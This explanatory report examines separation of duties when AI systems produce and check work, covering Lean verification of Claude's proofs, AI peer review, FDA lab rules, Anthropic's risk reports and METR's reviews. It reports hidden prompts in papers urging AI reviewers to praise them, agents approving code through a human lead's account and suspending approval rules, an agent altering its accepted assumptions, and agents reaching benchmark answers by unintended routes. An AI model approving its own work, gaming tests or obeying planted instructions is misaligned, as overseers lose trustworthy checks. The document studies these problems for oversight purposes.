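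Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Breitner then used AI to translate it into another programming language, producing a checker called con-ron. If con-leche were the only check on a proof by Claude, Claude would come uncomfortably close to certifying its own work. But the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running several checkers in the hope that they don't share a bug.

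### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

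The Riemann hypothesis is now proved. The communities that develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published nine days earlier. The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

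Dozens of people compiled the code. To check what it proved, volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The volunteers also exported the proof as plain data before running several checkers on it, so that malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines couldn't interfere.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the whole proof compiled and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's team confirmed that version too, using six checkers. Both versions also prove the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet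 L-functions.

Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, so an Anthropic agent helped check a proof by an Anthropic model. The agent's job was to run programs whose answers don't depend on who runs them. The arrangement would be poor if the agent had to judge the mathematics. Rubinstein also published the scripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked both versions too, so a misreported result would probably have come to light.

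| Duty | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Stating the hypothesis in Lean | Mathlib contributors, before the proof existed |
| Finding and writing the proof | Alpöge and Claude |
| Shortening it | Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude |
| Confirming that it proves the right statement | Lean and Mathlib communities, with two comparison programs |
| Checking every step | Lean's kernel and other checkers, run by people outside Anthropic |
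| Explaining the argument | Rubinstein and others, still in progress |

### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", forgetting that these include zero in Lean. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

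That mistake would become obvious when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. Suppose an author wants to prove something about all numbers of a certain kind, but defines the kind so that no number belongs to it. The kernel will then accept a proof of any claim about those numbers, because there can be no counterexample. This is the same problem as in the shipping example, where the code was consistent with the wrong rule.

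For the Riemann hypothesis, the main protection was that other people had written the statement earlier, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't adjust it to suit their proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement 16 months before Alpöge's release, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

Few statements are this easy to vet. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most unusual groups. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is somewhat reasonable, because a wrong definition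 could easily have made the theorem false. But it means relying on the system's own success to vet the statement, which is the one thing the kernel can't check.

A formal proof may be correct but not prove the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume it covers the main result.

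The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Lean then certifies the formal theorem, but a reader can't conclude that the written proof is sound. This problem didn't arise with Alpöge's release, which had no written proof.

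An author could also cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom could even be the theorem itself. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Rubinstein found only the three standard ones in both versions. Someone other than the author should run this check and decide which axioms are acceptable. In the quantum computing project described earlier, an agent itself changed the list of accepted assumptions.

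Finally, a proof may be valid without anyone understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove. These gaps don't make the theorem less certain, since the Lean version proves everything. But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true and whether its ideas could solve other problems, and they didn't learn either from checking the proof.

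### The invariant subspace problem

Anthropic's next major proof came with a paper, but the company did more of the checking itself. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that transform the points of a space. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a rotation about an axis moves nearly every point, but the axis stays in place. The problem is whether something similar always happens in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space important in physics. More exactly, it is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

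The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude on the writing. A formal version in Lean accompanied the paper.

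The history of the problem shows why a mechanical check is valuable. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer, that such a subspace always exists, but a gap emerged within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had solved a related problem in the 1980s, also published a proof that one always exists.

Anthropic's researchers were only partly independent as readers. They are people rather than copies of the model, so they may have noticed mistakes that another Claude would repeat. But they work for the company whose model wrote the proof, and they helped improve the paper. If the case for the proof had depended on their approval, it would have lacked managerial and financial independence.

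The formal check was more clearly separate, with two reservations. Anthropic's release included its own formal statement of the problem, so outsiders had to confirm that it was the right one. Anthropic also reported running con-leche and con-ron, which AI had largely written. An outside site, Go Check Yourself, then resolved both issues. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site rebuilt the proof without running Anthropic's scripts, passed it through the official kernel, nanoda and a third checker, and found that it used only the three standard axioms.

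The site wrote its own version of the statement using only Mathlib's definitions and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer was no for the broader class of Banach spaces. The site also tested the proof by removing the requirement that the subspace be closed. The theorem is false without that requirement, and Lean correctly rejected the altered proof. Go Check Yourself is not well known, but others can repeat its checks.

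The paper and the formal version differ slightly. For example, they define the limit that produces the operator in different ways, and one estimate in the Lean version has an extra factor of two. Anthropic lists these differences itself and acknowledges that no machine confirmed that the paper and the Lean code state the same theorem. The Lean proof therefore settles the problem, but readers still have to check the paper's argument. This is much easier than checking the Riemann proof because the paper is only five pages long. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days.

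### Why the rule works so well here

Separation of duties works for these proofs because checking a proof is mechanical and takes far less effort than finding one. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but Rubinstein ran six checkers on the shorter version in five hours. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. Very large proofs need powerful computers. Checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the Xena post required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even that requirement is small compared with the benefit of being able to ignore who wrote the proof.

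An AI reviewer may eventually approve a bad change if an agent keeps asking, but a sound kernel checks proofs mechanically and rejects the same false proof every time. The agent can therefore safely run the kernel as often as it likes while working, which helps it find its own mistakes. Unlike hidden software tests, the kernel's rules don't need to be secret.

A few other kinds of results have the same advantage. If someone finds the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. But most research is harder to check. To check whether a drug slows a disease, another team may have to repeat a trial that took years. A historian's explanation of a war depends on how to weigh incomplete and conflicting documents, and there is no fixed set of rules for doing that. Even a formal proof that a bridge can carry a certain load applies only to a mathematical model of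 the bridge, so someone still has to test whether the steel behaves as the model assumes.

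## Research papers, laboratory studies and tests of AI models

A proof checker can't verify most research results, so readers rely on someone other than the author to examine the work. Journals have long required this examination for papers, and US law requires it for many laboratory studies. Tests of AI models have no equally settled rule, and developers now use the models themselves to help with testing.

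### Authors who reviewed themselves

A journal normally sends a submitted paper to two or three experts, and an editor uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. Authors are not allowed to review their own papers, but in the early 2010s publishers discovered that some had easily done so.

Editors often struggle to find experts on a narrow subject, so many journals let authors suggest reviewers and provide their email addresses. Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean researcher who studied medicinal plants, suggested both real and invented scientists, with addresses that went to him or his colleagues. The reviews were favourable but usually asked for a few improvements, which made them look genuine. An editor became suspicious because the reviews often came back within a day. Moon confessed, and publishers retracted 28 of his papers, according to Ferguson, Marcus and Oransky (2014) in *The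 peer-review scam*.

In larger cases, the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from an engineering journal in 2014 after uncovering a ring of fake reviewer accounts, and Springer retracted 107 from the journal Tumor Biology in 2017.

The editors had a name, an address and a sensible report, but they could not tell from these who had written the review. Bashi AI's records had a similar weakness, since an approval from the technical lead's account could have come from an agent. The difference is that Moon set out to deceive, which he could do because the journals let the author supply the reviewer's contact details.

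### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

An automated research system can produce work and review it without deceiving anyone. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced the AI Scientist, which proposed ideas in machine learning, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them. The reviewer used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also one of the models that wrote the papers.

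Sakana's team tested the reviewer on papers that people had already judged for a major conference. Its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. It accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, but was less likely to reject a good paper (39% against 52%).

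These error rates matter more when most submissions are weak. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and 100 deserve acceptance. At those rates, the AI reviewer would accept 61 good papers and 279 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept 48 good ones and 153 bad ones. The AI reviewer finds more of the good papers, but someone who reads only the papers it accepts has to read more bad ones.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the AI Scientist and found that it sometimes presented established techniques as new. A reviewer with the same gaps in its knowledge could easily accept them as new.

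Sakana's team chose three papers written by a later version of its system and, with the organisers' permission, submitted them to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Outside review was a much better test than the system's built-in review, although people had picked the papers and workshops have lower standards than main conferences.

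Agents4Science, an online conference organised by James Zou and colleagues at Stanford in October 2025, made AI both the main author and the first reviewer. It received more than 300 submissions. AI reviewers built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored them, human experts examined the highest-scoring papers, and the conference accepted 48. The experts could reject papers that the AI reviewers had scored too generously, but could not restore good papers that had scored poorly. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, found them technically correct but not interesting or important.

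AI systems have improved greatly since then. Feige (2026) writes in his proposal *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major theoretical computer science conferences, is becoming more frequent. Conferences can no longer assume that an AI-written paper will be bad enough to reject quickly. Feige also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better.

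### What conferences allow

Many reviewers adopted AI before conferences had decided how to treat it. Pangram, which sells software that detects AI text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Such a review may still be independent of the paper's author, but it doesn't give the conference the expert judgment it asked for. Two reviewers who use the same model may also provide little more than one opinion.

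ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help from them. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a model include particular phrases in its review. They rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. The penalty works because many reviewers also submit papers.

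In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that authors had hidden instructions in 17 preprints, some telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. If a reviewer's model follows these instructions, the author has in effect written part of the review. GitHub has a similar but more visible problem, because someone submitting a change can edit the instructions that Copilot follows when reviewing it.

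The ACM Multimedia steering committee voted in December on a list of possible grounds for rejecting a paper without review (ACM Multimedia, 2025). The list included "clear proof of AI generated review" and hidden prompts meant to influence AI reviewers.

STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, began by using AI to give feedback and left the decisions to people. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* introduced the scheme, which let authors request an AI review before the submission deadline for the 2026 conference. Under STOC's terms, the organisers would not store the papers or use them to train the model. Such feedback helps honest authors fix mistakes without anyone having to trust the AI to judge the paper.

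In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee raises a different concern, that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and named. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in previous years.

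The video puts a person on record as able to explain the paper, so a poor explanation could embarrass them. It may also save reviewers time if they can tell from ten minutes of video that the author can't explain the main idea. But it doesn't separate duties, because it comes from the author. It also doesn't show that a theorem is true, and an AI could write the script for someone who understands little of the paper. A live conversation would be a stronger test, since a script can't anticipate every question, but holding 1,665 of them would be a lot of work.

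### The quality assurance unit

Peer reviewers usually see only the finished paper, so they can't tell whether the author invented the data. US rules for laboratory safety studies address this by requiring someone to watch the work.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its Good Laboratory Practice regulations after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for many manufacturers. In the 1970s, FDA investigators found fabricated results and records that didn't match what had happened to the animals. A court convicted three of the company's former officials in 1983, after the FDA had issued the regulations. They cover studies meant to support applications for products such as drugs and food additives.

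One of these regulations, 21 CFR 58.35, requires each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. For each study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it. The unit can be a single person, who may work on other studies, so even a small laboratory can comply.

When a laboratory gives a new drug to rats for two years, the quality assurance unit keeps a copy of the study plan and inspects the work at intervals, for example by watching technicians weigh and dose the animals. It signs a record of each inspection and must immediately report serious problems to the study director and management. It also checks that nobody departed from the plan without authorisation, and it compares the final report with the raw data. If the report lists four tumours in the high-dose group and the pathologist's records list six, the unit should catch the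 difference. It then signs a statement, included in the report, giving the dates of its inspections.

The unit doesn't repeat the experiment or decide whether the drug is safe. A badly designed study can pass if the staff follow the plan and report the results accurately. The unit also works for the laboratory, so it has less managerial and financial independence than an outside checker. FDA inspectors partly compensate for this because they can visit and examine the study records. They don't normally ask for the unit's findings, though, so that its staff can write frankly about problems.

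A checker with access to the plan, the logs and the raw results would suit a long project by AI agents better than a review of the final report alone. An agent can write a consistent report about an experiment that failed halfway through, or leave out nine attempts that gave a different answer. A checker with those records has a chance of noticing either problem.

### AI in laboratory records

The FDA's older record-keeping rules don't mention AI agents, but some of them apply well to agents. Under the laboratory regulations, a change to an automated data entry must leave the original readable, give a reason and identify the person responsible. The FDA's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and require each electronic signature to belong to one individual. Laboratories must manage signatures so that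 using someone else's would take at least two people working together. A laboratory would have trouble meeting that requirement if it let agents sign through a scientist's open account, as Bashi AI's agents did when they approved code through the lead's account.

These rules establish who is responsible for a record, but not whether an AI system's output is right. The FDA addressed the second question in January 2025 in draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about drugs. The agency asks companies to define what the model will do, assess the risk, and plan how to show that the model's output is credible. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

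In one FDA example, a model alone decides which patients in a trial can go home after taking a drug that may have life-threatening side effects. The FDA considers this high risk. In another, a model checks how much medicine is in each vial, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch. The second check lowers the model's influence, so the company needs less evidence about the model. Separation of duties therefore helps make a model acceptable, although the guidance leaves the details to each company.

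A European draft from July 2025 on drug manufacturing would keep generative AI out of uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, it would make qualified staff responsible for checking the AI's output.

The rule requires the quality assurance unit to be independent of the study's personnel but doesn't mention software, and neither draft closes this gap. If the study team has a model write the final report and the unit has the same model compare it with the raw data, the model may miss its own errors even though different people are using it. The unit could reduce this risk by checking the most important numbers by hand.

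### Models that help to test themselves

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe what a new model can do and how dangerous it might be. The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results, increasingly with help from the model being tested.

According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model to debug the software that was testing it because the team was short of time. Anthropic acknowledged a risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", but considered it small because it had found no evidence of dangerous misalignment in the model.

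That reassurance depends on the quality of the tests behind it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, another commentary, criticizes the card for consisting mostly of "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. If so, Claude helped to run or grade some of the tests used as evidence that it could safely work on its own tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says the team used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training and "diagnose test results and evaluations". OpenAI presented this as an achievement and was "blown away" by how much the model sped up its own development.

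A model can distort its results in this way without malicious intent. Suppose it answers 300 of 500 questions correctly, but a bug crashes the test on 20 of its correct answers and a loose grading rule accepts 20 wrong ones. The two errors happen to cancel, so the recorded score of 60% is right. The team then asks the model to find out why some questions fail. It fixes the crashes, and the score rises to 64%. Each repair was correct, but the score is now too high because nobody asked about the questions that passed.

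Anthropic later found errors that had inflated Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved detection system flagged 11 more cases in which a team of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers had relied on the developer to recheck answers that had already been marked correct.

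Models also screen records that nobody could read in full. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors talk to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the contractors' messages, and that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. As with RADAR's approvals at Meta, people would have to read a random sample of the conversations the model didn't flag to find out what it missed.

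In September 2026, Anthropic again relied on ratings by its own models when it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, but those ratings determined how much of it counted as led by Claude.

The estimate may be roughly right, and no team could read every record of the company's research. But whether Claude "led" a project is a matter of judgment, and a model may give too much weight to what the records contain. If a researcher had the main idea over lunch and then asked Claude to carry it out, the transcript could make Claude look like the leader. Such a bias, if consistent, would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a high figure advertises Claude's abilities but also suggests that the company is approaching one of its own safety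 thresholds.

### Claude reviews Anthropic's risk assessment

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. In a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote the threshold, collects most of the evidence and decides whether it has crossed it. It also revised the wording shortly before the August report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version acceptable but harder to parse, and argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should need a much stronger reason to change such rules when those rules are about to apply.

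Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers don't want. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began with a note that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

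Claude found the assessment candid and largely faithful, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also pointed out that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Finally, it criticized Anthropic for completely removing an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when Anthropic could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have deserved more detail if there had been more time. It published the review along with the report.

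Claude's review was useful because it revealed problems that readers couldn't have found themselves, but that doesn't make it independent. A model with a hidden flaw might miss the same flaw in the evidence or not report it, and Anthropic chose the question, the access and the time. The review's criticisms are worth following up, but its approval of the rest is much weaker evidence.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have asked for an external review of the report but hadn't done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should at least ask for one next time.

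### METR's outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, relied heavily on unpublished evidence about automated research, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it was able to do all of it.

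For the August report, METR could compare the public version with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

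The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but Anthropic's threshold was 2, and the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between the two numbers. A reader of the public report would have thought that the company was safely below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

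METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held around fifteen interviews. Most of them judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

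The public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. On this evidence alone, a sceptic could still argue that little had changed.

METR's conclusion also depends on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

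This reason is plausible, and withholding the details may even serve safety, since publishing them could speed up the whole industry. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, so even she had to trust her colleagues' reasons for thinking AI was the main cause.

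The terms of METR's work varied.

| METR's work in late 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Acceleration estimate and review of the research section, 5 November | Private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence for the estimate |
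| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit before METR signed off |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe it as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept their conclusions. The last row comes from METR (2026), whose summary appeared in Anthropic's own system card. METR learned the most from the November assessment, which also contained the most information to withhold from readers.

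METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration estimate, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. It controlled its own methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. METR was more independent than most of the AI reviewers in this report's earlier cases.

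Its main weakness was that Anthropic controlled access. The company could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR noted that if it criticised redactions, companies could deny it access in future. FDA inspectors don't face this risk, because a laboratory can't refuse the next inspection over an unwelcome finding.

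There is some reason to trust METR's judgment anyway. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. Mowshowitz would still like Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. That would let someone outside both organisations check METR's conclusions against the evidence without publishing details competitors could use.

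News outlets tended to report the conclusion without mentioning how hard it was to check. AP (2026), for example, opened its story with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Either basis is enough under the policy, but this wording let Anthropic accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

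## Rules for AI-maintained knowledge bases and research records

A company may let AI agents maintain the handbook its staff and other agents consult, and a laboratory may let them maintain its record of results. A wrong entry in either is as easy to overlook as an error in an encyclopedia, but another agent may act on it within seconds. The earlier cases offer some rules to adopt and several mistakes to avoid.

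### The cases side by side

| Case | What is approved | Who counts as a different party | Who can change the rule | What evidence remains | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bots | A task | The Bot Approvals Group | Wikipedia's editors | Public request, trial and edit history | Editors can revert edits, and administrators can block the bot |
| GitHub's required reviews | A pull request | Any account but the author's, or the requester's if Copilot wrote the code | The project's administrators | Account, version and time of each approval | New commits can cancel the approval before the merge |
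| Automated tests | A commit | The CI system, though the author may write the tests | Administrators, and often authors | Result of each run | The tests run again on later changes |
| Bashi AI | A pull request | A second account, which an agent may be using | Anyone using the lead's account, including agents | GitHub's records, plus transcripts for about 30 days | From 8 October, an extra security test runs after the merge |
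| Meta's RADAR | A change, or a script once | A risk model and an AI reviewer | Each organisation within Meta, for risk limits | Risk scores, reverts and incidents | People have a set time to reject an agent's change before it merges |
| Claude Code team | A change | An AI reviewer with a fresh context, and sometimes people | The team itself | Review findings, reverts and incidents | Staff get the new version before customers do |
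| Grokipedia | An entry or edit | Nobody, since Grok does both jobs | SpaceXAI | The site's own log | Readers can propose changes, and Grok decides |
| Riemann hypothesis | A theorem | Proof checkers that outsiders run | Lean's developers | The whole proof | Anyone can check it again |
| Laboratory safety studies | The conduct and report of a study | A quality assurance unit outside the study | The FDA | Study plan, raw data and inspection records | FDA inspectors can examine the records |
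| Anthropic's risk report | The company's own assessment | Claude, then METR | Anthropic | The report and reviews, with redactions | METR can publish its disagreement |

Nearly all of these arrangements leave a record of the decision and a way to respond to a bad one. They differ most in who counts as a separate party. GitHub compares accounts, the FDA's rule concerns people's roles in a study, and the Claude Code team accepts another session of the same model for some changes. The Riemann proof required the least trust in anyone, because a sound checker gives the same answer no matter who runs it.

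Several failures happened because authors could change the rule or its settings, whereas a laboratory can't amend the FDA's regulations to suit a study. On a few days in late September and early October, agents at Bashi AI suspended the approval requirement to let particular changes through.

Knowledge bases also lack a protection common in programming, where each change usually triggers tests of the old code along with the new.

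### ContextNest

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store for AI agents with built-in separation of duties. Each entry is a text file marked as a draft or as published, and agents normally receive only published ones. In "governed" mode, every new entry starts as a draft. Only a reviewer responsible for that part of the store can publish it, and reviewers can't publish versions they wrote. The server enforces this at its programming interface, so an agent can't avoid it by using a different app.

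Governed mode is off by default, so authors can publish their own work until someone turns it on. Even then, the server enforces the ban on publishing one's own work, and other software that reads the same files doesn't have to. An agent with write access to the folder could presumably mark its own draft as published without going through the server.

ContextNest might reveal such tampering afterwards. For each version *n* it calculates a fingerprint,

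*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁*, content, version number, editor, time),

where SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any input changes. If someone alters an old version, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. But as Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge, someone with write access can alter the fingerprints too. An organisation could guard against this by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, much as the Tow Center's copy of Grokipedia's log exposed decisions that had changed.

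A bigger gap is that the server compares the author's and reviewer's names but doesn't verify who or what is using them. It also gives agents a tool for publishing drafts. An agent working through the lead's account at Bashi AI would have passed the name check. Each version also names only one author, so a person who wrote one paragraph of someone else's entry could approve the whole entry.

The experiments in *ContextNest* test document retrieval, and none tests the approval rule. In one, Sulpovar and colleagues added outdated versions of six documents to a small store and asked a model 30 questions on which the old and new versions disagreed. The model answered 29 correctly (97%) when tags selected the documents, 28 (93%) with a keyword search that included the outdated versions, and 27 (90%) with a keyword search of current documents only. These results are weak evidence that approval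 improves answers, because the scores differ by only one or two questions and the keyword search that excluded outdated documents did worst. The team had not yet run its planned tests of tamper detection. Sulpovar has a financial interest in the company that develops ContextNest.

### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra offers principles rather than software in *Accountable partial understanding*. Dykstra assumes that nobody will fully understand everything agents do. Each claim about a system should therefore have a stated scope and assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a person responsible for it, and a list of what remains unknown. It should also be useful to the people who must act on it, and someone should keep it up to date.

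The principle most relevant to self-certification is that an agent shouldn't control the evidence for its own actions. If an agent writes a patch, writes the tests, summarises the results and declares them sufficient, Dykstra calls the outcome "a polished form of self-attestation". The agent should have no control over the approval policy, the logs, the tests used to judge its work or the list of unknowns. The separation needn't be perfect, but Dykstra doesn't count two models with the same prompts, tools, data and incentives as truly separate.

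Dykstra also proposes a test of whether a system notices that its knowledge is out of date. An auditor deliberately changes something a claim depends on, such as a software version, and measures how long the system takes to flag the claim. This would be easy to try on a knowledge base. But Dykstra presents a framework without measurements, so it is unknown how many errors these principles would prevent or how much work they would take.

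### A set of rules

Neither proposal is enough by itself, but together with the earlier cases they suggest seven rules.

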